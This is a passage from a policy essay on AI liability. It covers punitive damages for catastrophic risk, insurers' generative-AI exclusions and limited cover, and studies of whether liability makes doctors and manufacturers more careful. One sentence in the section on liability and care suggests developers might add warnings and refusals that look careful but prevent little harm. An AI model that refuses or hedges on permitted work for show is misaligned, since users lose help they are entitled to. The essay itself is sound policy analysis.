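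The legal obstacles are serious. Punitive damages usually require at least recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that no precedent bases them on harm that has not happened. He expects that legislatures would have to change this. But the Supreme Court has also found constitutional limits, which a statute cannot simply override. It said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be valid, and the award in the example is 100 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit.

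A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred. If it chose 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

Readers of Weil's summary worried that his plan would discourage only small incidents. He agreed that it would work poorly if catastrophes tend to happen without near misses, because courts would have few cases in which to award the damages. He also saw a danger that companies would eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings and do little about the catastrophe. To counter this, he wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small accident is linked to the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible in principle, but the jury would also have to guess how strong the link is.

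Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object more broadly that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators can take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Both positions fit the example, because a regulator that ordered the $20 million of enforcement would not need to know q.

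### What insurers will cover

An insurer can reward enforcement before anyone is hurt by charging a lower premium to developers that enforce their rules. In the third row of the table, a policy covering the developer's expected damages would cost about $32 million a year for a silent developer and $3 million for one that enforces its rule. The $29 million saving exceeds the $20 million cost of enforcement. But if the insurer can't tell the two developers apart and charges both the same premium, an insured developer saves $20 million by not enforcing a rule.

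Shavell's 1986 article makes the same point about compulsory insurance, which makes companies more careful if insurers can check their precautions and possibly less careful if they can't. Insurers can easily verify a safety device but not how well a company trains its staff. Likewise, they could test a filter for bomb-making requests fairly cheaply but would find it hard to judge whether human reviewers make good decisions.

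Companies that cannot pay for a disaster also have less reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 fully insured the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise bear.

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover, much as they once excluded hacking from standard policies and then sold separate cyber insurance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The other two apply only to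 advertising injury and to products and completed work, respectively. A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

Some insurers want to go further. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's unproven allegation that it used AI. AIG, however, obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it.

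These exclusions could affect the passer-by if the bomber used Claude through a small company's app. That company may owe Anthropic an indemnity, but if its insurance excludes AI, the indemnity is worth only what the company itself can pay.

Specialist insurers are starting to sell the missing cover. Allen reports that Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI before insuring it, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has tested. Checks like these could reward enforcement. But the policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, about 1% of the harm in the example.

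The largest developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough for a disaster. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, although Semafor noted conflicting accounts of the figure. That would pay for at most 7.5% of a $4 billion disaster. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance also did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive sets money aside, but no outsider checks the developer's safeguards.

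Allen gives two main reasons why insurers hold back. A fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas insurance works best when losses are unrelated. Insurers also know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. He thinks insurance could become an effective form of regulation if the federal government helped set standards and covered the most extreme losses.

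In a 2025 study that Allen discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. AI insurers competing for a few very large developers might do the same.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. Allen objects that the US has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses have built AI models into their operations. Allen's objection is stronger for faults that spread through those businesses than for misuse of a hosted model, which a single developer can monitor. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the nuclear scheme's cap on liability doesn't limit the damage an accident can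 do.

### Does liability make people more careful?

The example assumes that a developer responds to expected damages. No study has tested this on AI developers, but economists have tested it on doctors and manufacturers.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared soldiers at military hospitals, who could not sue under the *Feres* rule, with family members at the same hospitals, who could. They also studied soldiers who could sue because the closure of some base hospitals had sent them to civilian ones. They estimated that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, and found no measurable harm to those patients' health.

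Liability therefore seems to have changed what the doctors did, but the extra treatment did not make patients noticeably safer. Patients of military doctors sue the government, so the doctors do not pay malpractice awards themselves and were probably responding partly to the threat to their careers. AI developers might similarly add warnings and refusals that look careful but prevent little harm.

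*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) uses records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to compare states that changed their liability laws at different times. Complications of labour became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering, and less common after states limited joint and several liability, the rule that can make one defendant pay another's share. A doctor who can no longer rely on a richer hospital to pay the damages has more to lose from a mistake. States that changed their laws may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea behind q, that people take more care when they expect to pay for the harm themselves.

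Evidence from small aircraft suggests the opposite. A 1994 federal law barred most suits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes before and after they reached that age and found that losing the right to sue was associated with a roughly 14% lower chance of an accident. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful, for example by flying less at night. Pilots can do much more than the manufacturer to make flying an 18-year-old plane safer. With a hosted chatbot, however, the developer can still change the product, while a passer-by can do almost nothing to avoid a bomb built with the chatbot's help.

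In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell were sceptical of product liability for widely sold products. They argued that manufacturers already have good reasons to make these products safe, because customers abandon dangerous products and regulators set standards. They cited studies of several such products that found little evidence that lawsuits made them safer. They also estimated that paying a victim a dollar costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

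Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence fell far short of justifying the conclusion. A few studies that find no effect do not prove there is none. They also thought Polinsky and Shavell had overlooked the value of letting an injured person hold the responsible company to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their scepticism was justified.

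Polinsky and Shavell's argument about markets is much weaker for passers-by than for buyers. Customers have a selfish reason to avoid a car that injures its driver, but a chatbot that helps a bomber may still work well for everyone else. Their point about legal costs is harder to dismiss. In the first row of the table, a developer with only a written rule expects to pay $16 million a year in damages. If each dollar of damages brings a dollar of legal expenses, the lawsuits waste another $16 million and prevent nothing. When the developer enforces its rule, as in the third row, legal expenses are about $3 million a year. Lawsuits are therefore fairly good value only when they change behaviour.

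### Reputation, regulation and staff

Developers have other reasons to enforce their rules. Suppose a disaster would also cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, whether or not anyone sued. This adds $20 million a year to the cost of silence or a written rule, but only $5 million to the cost of enforcement. Enforcement is then the cheapest choice in all three rows. In the first row it costs $29 million, compared with $36.2 million for a written rule. Lost business of just over $520 million would be enough to make enforcement cheapest in the first row, and just over $200 million would be enough in the second.

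Reputation could therefore matter as much as liability. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risks Anthropic described to investors included Amodei's reputation and the company's relations with the Pentagon. But customers can punish a developer only if they learn what its model did, and they often learn it from a lawsuit. If courts dismissed these cases early, the logs and emails might never become public, and the damage to the developer's reputation would shrink too.

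Regulation can also change which option costs least. The fines under California's SB 53 are too small to affect the calculation much, but an order to withdraw a product could cost far more than most judgments. Allen notes that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The calculation also leaves out disagreements within a company and motives other than money. Reviewers at OpenAI reportedly urged their managers to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to keep two of its bans. If engineers would resign over an unenforced ban, the cost of a written rule includes replacing them. Values can also discourage enforcement. A developer that believes strongly in privacy may refuse to read users' conversations even where monitoring would save it money, and a belief in open access may lead another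 to publish its weights and give up the ability to monitor at all.
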